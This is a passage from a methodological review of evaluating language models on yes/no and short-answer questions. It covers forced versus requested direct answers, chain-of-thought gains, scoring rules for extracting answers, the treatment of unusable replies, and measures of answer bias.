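A model may not follow an instruction to answer in one word, so Lei and colleagues also tried forcing the answer. They started the model's reply with "The answer is" and the opening of an answer box, then let the model continue. They counted only the contents of that first box and ignored anything the model wrote afterwards. They tested four models this way, leaving out GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash because they could not confirm that either model's interface lets a tester begin the reply.

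With the one-word limit, average accuracy fell from 83.85% to 74.66% on yes/no questions, from 77.68% to 59.93% on multiple-choice questions, and from 83.78% to 32.76% on open-ended problems, compared with thinking off and no further instruction. Most of the yes/no drop disappears on closer examination, so it does not prove that the models had been relying on some reasoning with thinking off.

Nearly three quarters of the drop comes from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored 55.96% when forced to answer in one word, down from about 83%. In 468 of its 1,687 replies, it left the answer box empty, failed to close it or filled it with something unreadable. The scoring rule marked all 468 wrong, including one that left the box empty but then said the answer was no, because Hawaii is a state and not a territory. About 77% of DeepSeek's readable answers were correct. That is still some five points below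 its earlier score, but the forced runs also used a different version of the model, and the questions with readable answers may not be typical.

Most of the rest of the drop comes from a change in the questions. The two smaller Qwen models had previously answered all 3,270 BoolQ questions but answered only 1,000 in the forced runs, while the number of StrategyQA questions stayed at 687. This raised the share of questions from StrategyQA, the harder test, from 17% to 41%. When the earlier scores are recalculated for the new mix, each of the three Qwen models loses less than half a percentage point. A small loss is expected, since the models had already been giving bare answers to most of these questions. The losses were large on open-ended problems, which had prompted written reasoning almost every time.

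The researchers didn't cut the replies short, so the results also show what happens when a model explains itself after answering. Qwen3-235B went on to reason in about a third of its forced yes/no replies. Asked whether a certain crab could stretch out fully on a king-sized mattress, it answered "yes", compared the crab's leg span with the size of the mattress, and corrected itself to "no". But across the four models, only nine of the 783 yes/no replies that continued after a readable first answer later boxed a different one.

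The words have this effect only when they are part of the model's own reply. When the researchers put the same opening at the end of the user's message instead, the models began a new reply and reasoned much as before. Qwen3-32B then scored 93.6% on GSM8K, almost the same as with no limit.

### Requested answers that contain reasoning

Ariel and colleagues measured how much this failure to follow instructions distorts comparisons between models. They tested 29 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models with up to 35 billion parameters on questions from GSM8K, MATH-500 (competition problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language tasks). Each model answered every question under three conditions: with chain of thought, when asked to answer directly, and when forced to answer directly. To force a direct answer, the researchers opened the answer box in the model's reply and stopped the reply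 after at most 16 tokens. They repeated all three conditions with 24 versions of the prompt because small changes in wording affect accuracy.

They counted a requested answer as long if it was longer than 16 tokens. On average, 43% of the requested answers on each mathematics test were long, and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, the share ranged from 0% to 100% across models. Their strictest wording forbade showing any working under any circumstances, and a third of the answers were still long.

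Long answers do not always contain reasoning. Another language model checked a sample of 2,525 requested answers for steps towards the solution. It found at least one in 63% to 68% of the long answers on the mathematics tests and 44% of those on BIG-Bench Hard, but in almost none of the short answers. Most of the long answers without a step only restated the question or added similar text.

The long answers were also more accurate than forced direct answers, and their accuracy was closer to that of chain of thought. On MATH-500, 38.0% of the long answers were correct, while the same models got 17.7% of the same questions right when forced to answer directly and 46.9% with chain of thought.

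A simple formula describes the effect on a model's measured gain. Let C be its accuracy with chain of thought, F its accuracy with forced answers, and w the share of its requested answers that are long. If long answers are as accurate as chain of thought and short ones as accurate as forced answers, the accuracy R of its requested answers is

$$R = wC + (1 - w)F$$

and the gain from chain of thought over requested answers is

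$$C - R = (1 - w)(C - F)$$

A model that always reasons when told not to has w = 1, and chain of thought appears to add nothing.

Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model that Ariel and colleagues ran with its reasoning mode off, comes close to this. On MATH-500, chain of thought improved its accuracy by 2.7 percentage points over requested answers and by 16.0 points over forced ones. It had given long answers to 79% of the questions, so the formula predicts a gain over requested answers of 0.21 × 16.0, or 3.4 points, near the observed 2.7. On BIG-Bench Hard, where it gave long answers less often, the gains were 8.0 points over requested answers and 16.2 over forced ones.

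This changes which models seem to benefit most from chain of thought. Suppose it adds 40 points to model A's forced answers and 20 to model B's, but A's requested answers are long 80% of the time and B's only 10%. Measured against requested answers, A gains 8 points and B gains 18, so B appears to benefit more. Among the 29 models, 18% to 21% of all pairs changed order in this way, depending on the test. Even among the 314 pairs on MATH-500 whose gains were more than five points apart under both measurements, 50 changed order.

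Forced answers were also less sensitive to wording. On GSM8K, rewording the sentence that asked for the final answer reversed 13% of the pairs when the researchers requested answers, but only 1% when they forced them.

Examples in the prompt can have a similar effect. On GSM8K, first showing the model five questions with bare answers cut the share of long replies from 44% to 4%. As a result, the examples appeared to reduce accuracy by 5.7 points with requested answers, but they raised it by 2.9 points with forced ones. This supports the previous section's suggestion that solved examples made the navigation answers more consistent by shortening the replies.

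None of the three tests consists of yes/no questions, though some BIG-Bench Hard tasks offer a choice between two words. Lei and colleagues' results suggest that the problem is smaller on ordinary yes/no questions, because the five models whose thinking can be switched off gave bare answers to almost all of them under the strict instruction. The problem could easily return on questions that require calculation, or with a milder instruction. Researchers can check for it just by counting the long replies, which requires no answer key.

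### When more reasoning does not help

*Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) had less favourable results than those described so far, in which reasoning mostly helped or made no difference. Asking models without a reasoning mode to think step by step generally raised their average accuracy a little, but it also made their answers more variable and sometimes led to errors on questions they otherwise got right. For reasoning models, the request brought little or no improvement and took considerably more time. Many models already reasoned without being asked, so the request changed little for them.

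Average accuracy can rise while the model becomes less dependable on easy questions. Suppose a model that answers directly always gets the same 28 questions right on a 40-question test and the other 12 wrong. With chain of thought, its probability p of answering correctly falls from 1 to 0.95 on each of the 28 and rises from 0 to 0.5 on each of the 12. Its expected score rises from 28 to 32.6, but its chance of getting all of the original 28 right in one run falls from 100% to about 24%. A user whose questions resemble those 28 would be better off with direct answers.

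Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, makes a stronger case for short replies. Among 1,485 problems from five tests, Hakim found 115 on which models with at most 10 billion parameters did better than models with 70 billion or more. On these problems, four larger models averaged 40.2% accuracy with no length limit and 66.5% when told to keep their replies short (under 50 words for mathematics and under 10 for reading comprehension). The same instruction lowered the accuracy of three small models by 3.1 points. Hakim concludes that the large models' long replies had led to errors.

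The 26-point gain doesn't apply to questions in general. Hakim chose the 115 problems because large models had done badly on them, so almost any change to the prompt would probably raise their scores somewhat. Hakim also picked the large models partly because they tend to overthink, and calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier.

On the yes/no problems from BoolQ, by contrast, the small models' lead over the large ones grew slightly under the brevity limit, from 23.5 to 24.3 points. Hakim suggests that some elaboration helps on these questions because a model must connect several sentences of a passage. Both groups became less accurate when the prompt asked for the answer alone. However, the large models' median reply was still 57 tokens long, so they often did not follow the instruction.

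Asking for a short explanation is a different experimental condition from asking for a bare answer. In ten words, a model can state one fact and a conclusion, which may be all a StrategyQA question needs, but in one word it can give only the answer.

### Matching the condition to the question

A free reply shows how accurate a model is when people use it without special instructions. If a company plans to put "answer yes or no only" into its prompt, the requested direct answer is the right condition to test, using the company's exact wording. The score then includes long replies given despite the instruction, which will also occur in use. Ariel and colleagues recommend also reporting the share of long replies, since a model with a high share may be accurate only because it doesn't follow the instruction.

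The forced direct answer comes closest to showing what a model can work out without writing anything. It also lets the tester read p from the token probabilities where the service provides them. But starting a model's reply for it can disrupt the answer, as DeepSeek's empty boxes show, and one of the models Ariel and colleagues tested also answered unusually when they did this. To reduce this problem, they reran BIG-Bench Hard with the models restricted to each question's possible answers, so that every reply was readable. The reversals between models remained.

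When a reasoning model gives a one-word reply after hidden reasoning, the test measures its accuracy for a reader who wants only the verdict. It doesn't measure how the model would do without reasoning, and comparing this reply with the same model's free reply tests only the effect of the visible text's length. To measure what reasoning contributes, a tester needs a condition in which the model doesn't reason. Testers can't create that condition with flagship models that always think and don't let users start the reply.

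The choice between requested and forced answers can affect which models a team gives chain of thought. Ariel and colleagues imagined a team that can use chain of thought for only a third of its models and gives it to those that gain most. If the team ran its models with requested answers but chose them by their gains over forced answers, it lost about 13 percentage points per chosen model on MATH-500, compared with choosing by gains over requested answers. With the opposite mistake, it lost 2 to 3 points on the three main tests. For a team that doesn't yet know how it will use its models, they suggest splitting a small trial between requested and forced answers. On all four tests they tried, including one with questions about Wikipedia passages, this led to smaller worst-case losses than using either condition alone.

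## How replies are turned into right and wrong

Every accuracy score depends on a scoring rule that classifies each reply as "yes", "no" or unusable before comparison with the answer key. Such a rule can mark a correct reply wrong, as happened with DeepSeek-V4-Flash's empty answer box in the previous section.

### Reading a yes or no from a reply

The simplest rule is to use the reply's first word. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar in many languages, checks whether a reply begins with "yes" or "no". If it doesn't, Claude Haiku 4.5 classifies the reply without being told which model wrote it. Fewer than 2% of replies needed this second step. The first-word rule works less often when a model writes conversationally. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), an older Llama model replied like a casual friend, and the first word settled only 67% of its replies. The researchers then searched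 the opening sentences for "yes" or "no", then for phrases such as "I agree", which left 4% of the replies unusable. Another model checked 100 of the replies settled by these two later steps and agreed with 95 or 96 of the classifications.

A second kind of rule searches for the final answer. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) checks a reply's answer boxes from last to first, so that a tentative early answer cannot override the conclusion. This kind of rule suits models that reason before they answer. It can fail when a model answers first and explains afterwards, because a reply that begins with "Yes" may end with "there is no other possibility", and the rule may take that "no" as the answer.

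Testers can also have a person or another model read the whole reply. This judge can handle unusual wording but needs instructions for replies in which the model changes its answer. The judge in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) records no answer when a model mentions the right answer, contradicts it and never commits to a conclusion.

Finally, testers can limit the model's output to "yes" or "no", or they can compare the probabilities of the two words. Every reply is then usable, but the model cannot write out its reasoning or correct itself.

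Suppose a model is asked the question from the first section, whether every green figure must be a triangle if every triangle is green. The correct answer is no. The model replies, "Yes, they must all be triangles. But a green square would also fit, so in fact the answer is no." The table shows how this invented reply is scored.

| Scoring rule | Answer recorded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First word | Yes | Wrong |
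| Last "yes" or "no" | No | Right |
| Judge looks for the final conclusion | No | Right |
| Judge rejects replies that contradict themselves | None | Unusable |
| Reply must be a single word | None | Unusable |
| Output restricted to "yes" or "no" | Probably yes, since the reply began that way | Probably wrong |

If the correct answer were yes, the first-word rule would mark the same reply right and the last-word rule would mark it wrong. Such replies are probably rare in most tests. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that contradictory answers were the most common reason its scoring program could not extract an answer, but the program failed on only 1.3% of 500 hand-checked replies (six or seven).

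### Errors made by the scoring rule

Ordinary differences in format can distort accuracy scores more than contradictions do. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) asked 36 models to end their replies with "Final answer:" and scored them with a rule that searched for those words. It compared the results with the verdicts of a judge model, which agreed with human raters 97.5% of the time. On multiple-choice questions, the search rule underestimated Qwen-3 32B's accuracy by almost 24 percentage points, and the model fell about 18 places in the ranking. The rule's score for Gemma-3 27B was almost exactly right.

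Replies with no extractable answer explain only half a point of Qwen's loss. The rest of the loss came from replies where the rule extracted something but failed to match it to the correct option. Scoring can therefore be wrong even when few replies are unusable. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) found a similar problem with the same two model families. A search rule put Gemma-3-27B ahead of Qwen-3-32B on the MMLU test, while human raters and model judges put Qwen ahead.

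A more tolerant rule can recover many of these answers at little risk. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) uses one for its main results because an exact-format rule rejects clear answers over small variations in format. Ariel and colleagues scored their replies under both rules, and human raters confirmed 98.1% of the answers that only the tolerant rule had credited.

On yes/no questions, a scoring rule can also miss one answer more often than the other. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) measured how earlier answers in a conversation influence a model's next yes/no judgement. Temkit's first scoring program missed some "yes" replies, so the models seemed to say "no" too often even in fresh conversations. When Temkit made the program treat both answers alike and rescored the same 75,898 replies, the measured influence grew from 0.14 to 0.17 standard deviations. In an ordinary accuracy test, the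 same fault would lower the score on questions whose answer is yes and look like a model bias towards "no".

### One-word and open-length replies in 2023

The best-known comparison of one-word and longer replies to yes/no questions shows how hard it is to separate a model's behaviour from the scoring. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, a preprint they later revised, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023) tested seven models, all now long outdated: ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Llama 2, Bard, Falcon, Mixtral and Gemini. They wrote 40 questions about short texts, half with the answer yes and half no. One text says that John deceived Mary and that Lucy was deceived by Mary, and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy.

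Each model got every question three times with no length limit and three times with the added instruction "Answer using just one word". That made 240 replies per model and 1,680 in all. The researchers also tested 400 people, half of them in each setting. Each person answered 20 of the questions three times.

The models were more accurate in the one-word setting. The odds of a right answer were about 2.8 times as high as in the open-length setting. For a typical question and model, the published estimates correspond to an accuracy of about 44% with open-length replies and 69% with one-word replies. People did about equally well in both settings, at roughly 95%. (These figures come from a statistical model, and the raw averages differ somewhat. People's raw average was about 90%.)

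One-word replies were also more stable. Dentella and colleagues called a model stable on a question if its three answers were all yes or all no, which would happen a quarter of the time with random answers. The estimated share of questions with stable answers rose from 71% to 80% in the one-word setting, making the odds of stability about 1.6 times as high. People were stable on about 90% of questions in both settings.

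Limiting replies to one word did not make every model more accurate. GPT-4 had the highest accuracy over the two settings combined, at 83%. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4's one-word accuracy was 81%, so it must have scored about 85% with open-length replies. Falcon scored 66% overall and 76% with one word, which implies about 56% without the limit.

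### Why the one-word scores were higher

Dentella and colleagues introduced the one-word setting because they noticed that long replies often contained contradictory, irrelevant and eventually incorrect statements. They do not count such replies but give one example. They asked Gemini whether someone had read to Franck, given the sentence "John read to himself, Anthony and Franck". The correct answer is yes, but Gemini's reply listed reasons for both answers and concluded that the matter was uncertain, partly because it was unclear what John was reading.

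Gemini's reply is undecided. A one-word limit can raise the score on such questions even if the model understands them no better. If a model leaves 30% of the questions undecided and the tester marks those replies wrong, forcing the model to guess would add about 15 points to its score.

The researchers also scored the two settings differently. Most of the models wrote explanations even when told to use one word, and only GPT-4 and Falcon complied fairly often. In the one-word setting, the coders therefore scored only the first relevant piece of information. If the correct answer was yes, they marked a reply such as "Yes ... so in fact the answer is no" right. In the open-length setting, they also considered the rest of the reply, so the same text could be marked wrong.

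Another coding rule should have favoured the open-length setting. The coders were to mark a long reply right if it contained no clear error, even if it did not directly give the correct answer. They do not seem to have applied this rule consistently. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better* (Rakshit, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the coders marked Mistral's Mixtral wrong for replying that the text did not provide enough information to tell whether Molly had hugged John. They also marked Falcon wrong for answering "Yes, Andrew was laughed at by Molly in this context", although the correct answer was yes.

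To see how common such cases were, Rakshit and colleagues had 350 people judge all 840 open-length replies. They overturned a score only if at least 80% of the raters disagreed with it. This changed 191 replies from wrong to right and 54 from right to wrong. The net gain of 137 replies would raise the models' open-length accuracy by about 16 percentage points, roughly two thirds of the apparent advantage of one-word replies.

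That estimate is rough. For 38% of the replies, fewer than 80% of the raters agreed on whether the original score was right. Rakshit and colleagues also rechecked only the open-length replies, so any errors in the one-word scores would remain. But the correction is large enough that the original comparison cannot show how much reply length itself mattered.

Some of the disagreement concerns the answer key. Two fifths of the questions ask about kissing, hugging or greeting, which people usually do to each other. A reader told that Molly kissed Donna may assume that Donna kissed Molly back, but the key counts only "no" as correct when the question is whether anyone kissed Molly. Dentella and colleagues acknowledge this reading, and Rakshit and colleagues found that people also did worse on these questions. In their own test of 120 people, accuracy was 85% when the text stayed visible and 73%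 when the question appeared after the text had disappeared. GPT-4's one-word score of 81% lies between the two.

### Were the repetitions independent?

All the open-length questions came before the one-word questions. If each prompt started a new conversation, this order would matter little unless a provider changed its model partway through. If the prompts shared one conversation, it would already have contained each question three times, along with the model's explanations, before the model had to answer in one word. The model could then have copied its conclusion from those explanations.

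The preprint does not specify whether each repetition began a new conversation, but Rakshit and colleagues infer from the recorded replies that it did not. They point out that a model may treat a repeated question as a sign that its first answer was wrong, and change it. In Temkit's results, a run of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers shifted a model's next answer by about five percentage points on average. The 2023 stability figures may therefore combine random variation with reactions to the earlier conversation, so they are not estimates of how often a model changes its answer when each prompt starts a new conversation.

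### The same questions on later models

*Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026), which shares two researchers with the original study, translated the 40 questions into 11 other languages and tested GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model answered the questions in 40 independent runs, with three repetitions per run. In English, GPT-4o got 82% right, Grok-3 91% and DeepSeek-V3 75%, compared with 94% for people. The coders accepted "yep" and typing errors but marked "unclear" and "maybe" wrong.

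Moskvina and colleagues used only the one-word setting, because the earlier study had found it more favourable to models. Their results do not show whether that advantage still exists. In December 2025, Rakshit and colleagues gave the English questions to two reasoning models, o1-mini and GPT-5, three times each at temperature 0. Both models answered every question correctly, so neither format could have scored higher. Neither team compared one-word with open-length replies on the newer models.

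Rakshit and colleagues also rescored Llama 2, one of the original seven models, by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" after each text. The correct answer was more probable on all 40 questions, whereas the model's written replies had been right only 66% of the time across the two settings. The probabilities measure which answer the model was more likely to give at that point. The score for written replies is based on what a user would have read, so it also reflects any later change of direction in the reply, as well as any error by the coders.

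### Unusable replies in a test of simple logic

In Raganato and colleagues' test of geometric figures, many replies were neither yes nor no, even though each question ended with "Answer with yes or no only." The test has 108 questions, each in four versions: the original, one that states how many sides each figure has, one that replaces words like "triangle" with invented ones like "marmal", and one that reverses the final question so that the correct answer changes. The researchers ran all 432 questions three times on each of 24 models, most of them from 2023 or 2024.

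GPT-4 was the most accurate, at 72%, followed by Qwen1.5-72B at 71%. Most of the others did about as well as always answering "no" (51%). Two StableLM models did much worse, at 38% and 39%. About 30% of their replies did not begin with "yes" or "no", and Raganato and colleagues marked these wrong. Counting only the replies that did, the two models got about 55% and 56% right, slightly better than guessing. When the prompt included six solved examples, all their replies began with "yes" or "no", and both models scored about 53%.

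Scores can fall below 50% for reasons other than unusable replies. Qwen1.5-1.8B scored 43%, although Raganato and colleagues saw unusable replies only from the StableLM models when they asked for the answer alone.

In another experiment, they asked the models to give a rationale either before or after the answer. With the rationale first, a reply had to end with "yes" or "no", and about 20% of the replies from six models did not. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of four of these models and of GPT-4. The last column is a rough recalculation that leaves out 20% of the rationale-first replies.

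| Model | Answer only | Rationale after answer | Rationale before answer | Rationale before answer, usable replies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-small | 67.4 | 68.8 | 53.8 | about 67 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 59.3 | 58.1 | 47.1 | about 59 |
| StableLM 2 12B | 39.4 | 49.3 | 20.9 | about 26 |
| Llama 2 7B | 53.9 | 61.2 | 21.8 | about 27 |
| GPT-4 | 72.3 | 72.9 | 74.9 | not recalculated |

Unusable replies could account for all of the apparent loss from reasoning first in Phi-3-small and Yi-1.5-9B. Reasoning first can help a model, but these two gained nothing from it here, even after the correction.

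The low scores of StableLM and Llama 2 need another explanation. Even if all of Llama 2's unusable replies had been right, it would have scored only 42%, still below chance. The rule may have misread some replies that contained an answer, or the approximate figure may understate how many unusable replies these models gave. Raganato and colleagues say that unusable replies explain only part of the decline.

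### What to do with unusable replies

The way unusable replies are scored can change which model looks better. In a hypothetical test of 100 yes/no questions, Model A gives 70 usable replies, of which 56 are right, and Model B gives 100 usable replies, of which 70 are right. Model A scores 80% if its 30 unusable replies are left out, which is higher than Model B's 70%, but it scores 56% if they are counted as wrong.

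| Treatment of unusable replies | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 56% | 70% |
| Drop them | 80% | 70% |
| Credit them as guesses | 71% | 70% |

Crediting the replies as guesses gives A half a point for each of the 30, or 15 points on top of its 56. In general, if a is the accuracy on usable replies and u the share of unusable ones, the three scores are

$$(1-u)\,a, \qquad a, \qquad (1-u)\,a + \frac{u}{2}$$

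Counting unusable replies as wrong makes sense when the user needs a yes or no, for example because another program will act on it. The score is then the chance of getting a usable, correct answer. This method also prevents a model from improving its score by avoiding hard questions. But the score depends on both reasoning and following the format, so a score of 56% does not show that A reasons only slightly better than chance.

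Dropping unusable replies is defensible when the cause has nothing to do with the question, such as a broken connection. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) drops multiple-choice replies when neither its search rule nor a model judge can find an answer in them, and reports how many it dropped alongside the accuracy. But models often fail to answer harder questions. If A's 30 unusable replies all came on difficult questions, its 80% accuracy was measured on an easier set of questions than B's.

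Counting each missing answer as a guess, worth half a point, is useful for comparing a model with the 50% expected from chance, or with people who had to choose an answer. It estimates what the model would score if a coin toss replaced each missing answer. It describes a product's accuracy poorly, because users get no such coin toss. It also assumes that the model had no idea of the answer, but a reply that reasons correctly and then omits the final word deserves more than half a point.

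The choice matters most when models differ in how often they give unusable replies, and the differences can be large. In *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026), a Qwen and a Llama model checked claims from three collections. Each case required two to six answers, and the researchers flagged the case if any of them was unusable. They flagged at most 0.2% of Qwen's cases but 2% to 15% of Llama's, depending on the collection and answer format.

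When it is unclear how to count unusable replies, testers can calculate the highest and lowest possible scores. Model A would score 56% if all its unusable replies were wrong and 86% if they were all right, so these replies alone make it uncertain whether A is better than B. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) drops unusable replies but also reports results with them counted as failures, because they may not be spread randomly over the questions. Temkit could not read 7% of the replies and found that the measured influence of 0.17 standard deviations could range from 0.03 to 0.32, depending on the missing answers.

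If testers sample each question repeatedly, drop the unusable replies and pool the rest, questions that the model often fails to answer get less weight. Suppose a model gives ten usable replies to one question, and nine are right. On a second question, only two of its ten replies are usable, and both are wrong. Nine of the 12 usable replies are right, or 75%, but the average of the two questions' accuracies is 45%. Averaging within each question first keeps the weights equal, although the second question's accuracy is then based on only two replies. If every unusable reply counts as wrong, both methods give 45%, and p is the chance that a single try produces a usable and correct answer.

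## Preferences for yes or no

A model that favours one answer can get a misleading score even if every reply is scored correctly. If "yes" is correct for 70% of the questions on a test, a model that always answers "yes" scores 70%, whatever the questions are. Repeated runs don't reveal this bias, because each one gives exactly 70%.

Few models are so extreme, but a milder answer bias distorts the score in the same way.

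### Separating bias from accuracy

To detect answer bias, testers can mark yes-questions (those whose correct answer is yes) separately from no-questions. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, use the two accuracies to define a bias and a floor:

$$\text{bias} = A_{\text{yes}} - A_{\text{no}}, \qquad \text{floor} = \min(A_{\text{yes}}, A_{\text{no}})$$

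The bias is +100 percentage points for a model that always answers yes and −100 for one that always answers no. Both models have a floor of 0%. A coin toss has a floor of 50% in the long run.

As an illustration, take an invented test with 28 yes-questions and 12 no-questions. Three invented models each get 28 of the 40 right.

| Invented model | Yes-questions right | No-questions right | Score | Bias (points) | Floor | Expected score on a balanced test |
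|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 28 of 28 | 0 of 12 | 70% | +100 | 0% | 50% |
| Leans towards yes | 25 of 28 | 3 of 12 | 70% | +64 | 25% | 57% |
| Hardly leans | 20 of 28 | 8 of 12 | 70% | +5 | 67% | 69% |

The last column is the average of the two accuracies, M. If π is the share of yes-questions, then

$$\text{accuracy} = M + \left(\pi - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\times\text{bias}, \qquad \text{floor} = M - \tfrac{1}{2}\,|\text{bias}|$$

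For the second model, M is 57% and the bias adds 0.2 × 64, or about 13 points.

The second formula also shows a weakness of the floor, which falls both when a model cannot tell yes-questions from no-questions and when it can but leans strongly toward one answer. A floor below 50% therefore does not prove that a model is guessing. On short tests the floor also tends to come out too low, because it always uses whichever half of the questions happened to score lower. Answering a balanced 40-question test once by coin toss would give a floor of about 44% on average.

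Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human judgements, measures the two causes separately. Sensitivity (d′) is how well a judge tells the two kinds of question apart, and the criterion (c) is how reluctant the judge is to say yes:

$$d' = z(A_{\text{yes}}) - z(1 - A_{\text{no}}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(A_{\text{yes}}) + z(1 - A_{\text{no}})\right]$$

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows why a single accuracy figure is not enough. On a test of when to call an outside tool, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 65% and 64%. But Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most questions, including many where it should not have.

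### Inferences with "probably" and "might"

Hasan and colleagues wrote 14,320 prompts about people attending parties and similar events. In one, Savir is probably going to be at the party, the question is whether it is true that Savir might be there, and the answer is yes. In another, Savir only might be there, and the question is whether it is true that Savir probably will be. The answer counted as correct is no, because something can be possible without being probable. The prompts cover ten valid and three invalid patterns of inference, with different names, activities and wordings. Negated wordings, such as "Is it false that ...?", reverse the correct answer.

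The researchers gave 29 models each prompt once at temperature 0 and scored the first word of the answer. Only nine models had a floor above 50%. The table shows six of the 29. The last column uses only the questions without negation.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on yes-questions | Accuracy on no-questions | Bias (points) | Floor | Floor without negated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
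| Gemma 4 31B | 81.8% | 67.5% | 87.1% | −20 | 67.5% | 97.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.6% | 57.0% | 81.6% | −25 | 57.0% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 65.6% | 45.5% | 79.9% | −34 | 45.5% | 67.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.3% | 49.5% | 46.9% | +3 | 46.9% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 55.6% | 94.8% | 21.8% | +73 | 21.8% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 54.8% | 93.8% | 9.5% | +84 | 9.5% | 3.0% |

Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, answered yes to almost every question. Its floor was 9.5% because it rarely answered no-questions correctly, although its overall accuracy of 54.8% looks slightly better than guessing.

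Hasan and colleagues describe the other 20 models as no better than chance, which is too harsh. With valid and invalid inferences weighted equally, 23 of the 29 models averaged above 50%, though several only barely. Ranking models by the floor can even put them in a doubtful order. DeepSeek-R1 32B has a much lower floor than Llama 3.1 8B, but its two accuracies average 58%, against 48% for Llama. DeepSeek could tell valid inferences from invalid ones to some extent, while Llama answered almost at random.

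The results also apply only to direct answers. The researchers switched reasoning off wherever they could and gave OpenAI's gpt-oss models the lowest reasoning setting. This probably hurt models trained to reason at length. DeepSeek-R1 7B gave no usable answer to 61.5% of the prompts, and each of these counted as wrong. Users of current flagship models that always reason would not encounter this condition.

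Some of the low scores come from ambiguous English. When asked "Does it not follow that Savir might be there?", many people would say "yes" to mean that it does follow, but the correct answer in the key is "no". Average accuracy on this wording was 29%, compared with 49% to 58% on the other four negated wordings.

A further comparison suggests that strong models read such questions the way many people do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 78.5% right when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid", but 17.5% when it used "not correct" or "not valid". Its share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. Given the test's mix of valid and invalid inferences, these figures imply that, with the second wording, Sonnet said yes to roughly 96% of the valid conclusions and 54% of the invalid ones. Answer bias alone cannot produce this pattern. Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread*, a study of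 how models judge texts, that a bias shifts the threshold for all items alike, so it cannot make "yes" more common where the answer is no than where it is yes. Sonnet probably took "Is it not correct that ...?" as an invitation to agree.

Questions that begin "Is it false that ...?" pose another difficulty. Given that Savir might be at the party, the answer key counts "yes" as correct for "Is it false that Savir probably will be at the party?" But the premise leaves open whether Savir probably will be, so a careful reader could refuse to call it false. All nine models with a floor above 50% scored below 50% on negated questions about invalid inferences. Gemma 4 31B got only 85% of questions right with "true" or "false", but practically all of them with "valid to conclude" or "invalid to conclude", which avoid this difficulty. The difficulty does not explain every model's errors, since gpt-oss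 120B did much worse with "valid" and "invalid" than with "true" and "false".

Removing the negated questions raises the number of models above 50% only from nine to ten, but it changes the results for the strongest models considerably, as the last column of the table shows. The evidence for severe answer bias in many small models is therefore solid, while the modest floors of the best models are due in large part to how the test negates its questions.

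Asking each prompt only once is less of a problem here because random variation largely averages out over thousands of prompts. However, a single answer cannot show whether a model would make the same error every time or only sometimes. The 14,320 prompts are also variations on 13 patterns, so the results provide little evidence about other kinds of reasoning.

### Which answer models prefer

Models do not all lean the same way. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with survey statements, and instead reported a lean towards "no" in English. Braun put questions about legal texts to five models that are now old, at temperature 1 and with one-word answers. In a neutral version, the model had to choose between two labels, such as "valid" and "void". Other versions used wordings such as "Is this clause valid?" or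 "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" The table gives the number of answers out of 3,394 in English.

| Model | Second label ("void") in the neutral version | "No" to "Is it valid?" | "No" to "Do you disagree that it is valid?" | First label ("valid") in the neutral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 479 | 1,391 | 1,390 | 2,915 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 690 | 2,088 | 734 | 2,704 |
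| Gemma 2 27B | 409 | 996 | 1,605 | 2,985 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,626 | 2,131 | 269 | 1,768 |
| GPT-4o | 1,265 | 2,145 | 1,476 | 2,129 |

Changing the neutral question to "Is it valid?" made all five models reject the first label more often. Braun then compares how often each model answered "no" to the "disagree" question with the figures in the first column. Four models gave more "no" answers to the "disagree" question, and Braun concludes that models prefer the word "no" regardless of its meaning.

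On another reading of the counts, the models seem to have rejected whatever label the question proposed, saying "no" in one version and "yes" in the other. A "no" to the "disagree" question means that the clause is valid, so a consistent model would say "no" as often as it answered "valid" in the neutral version. All five said it less often. However, the neutral version always named "valid" first, which may have inflated the number of "valid" answers. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, similarly objects that Braun's questions ran in only one direction and so cannot separate a preference for a word from a tendency to disagree. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

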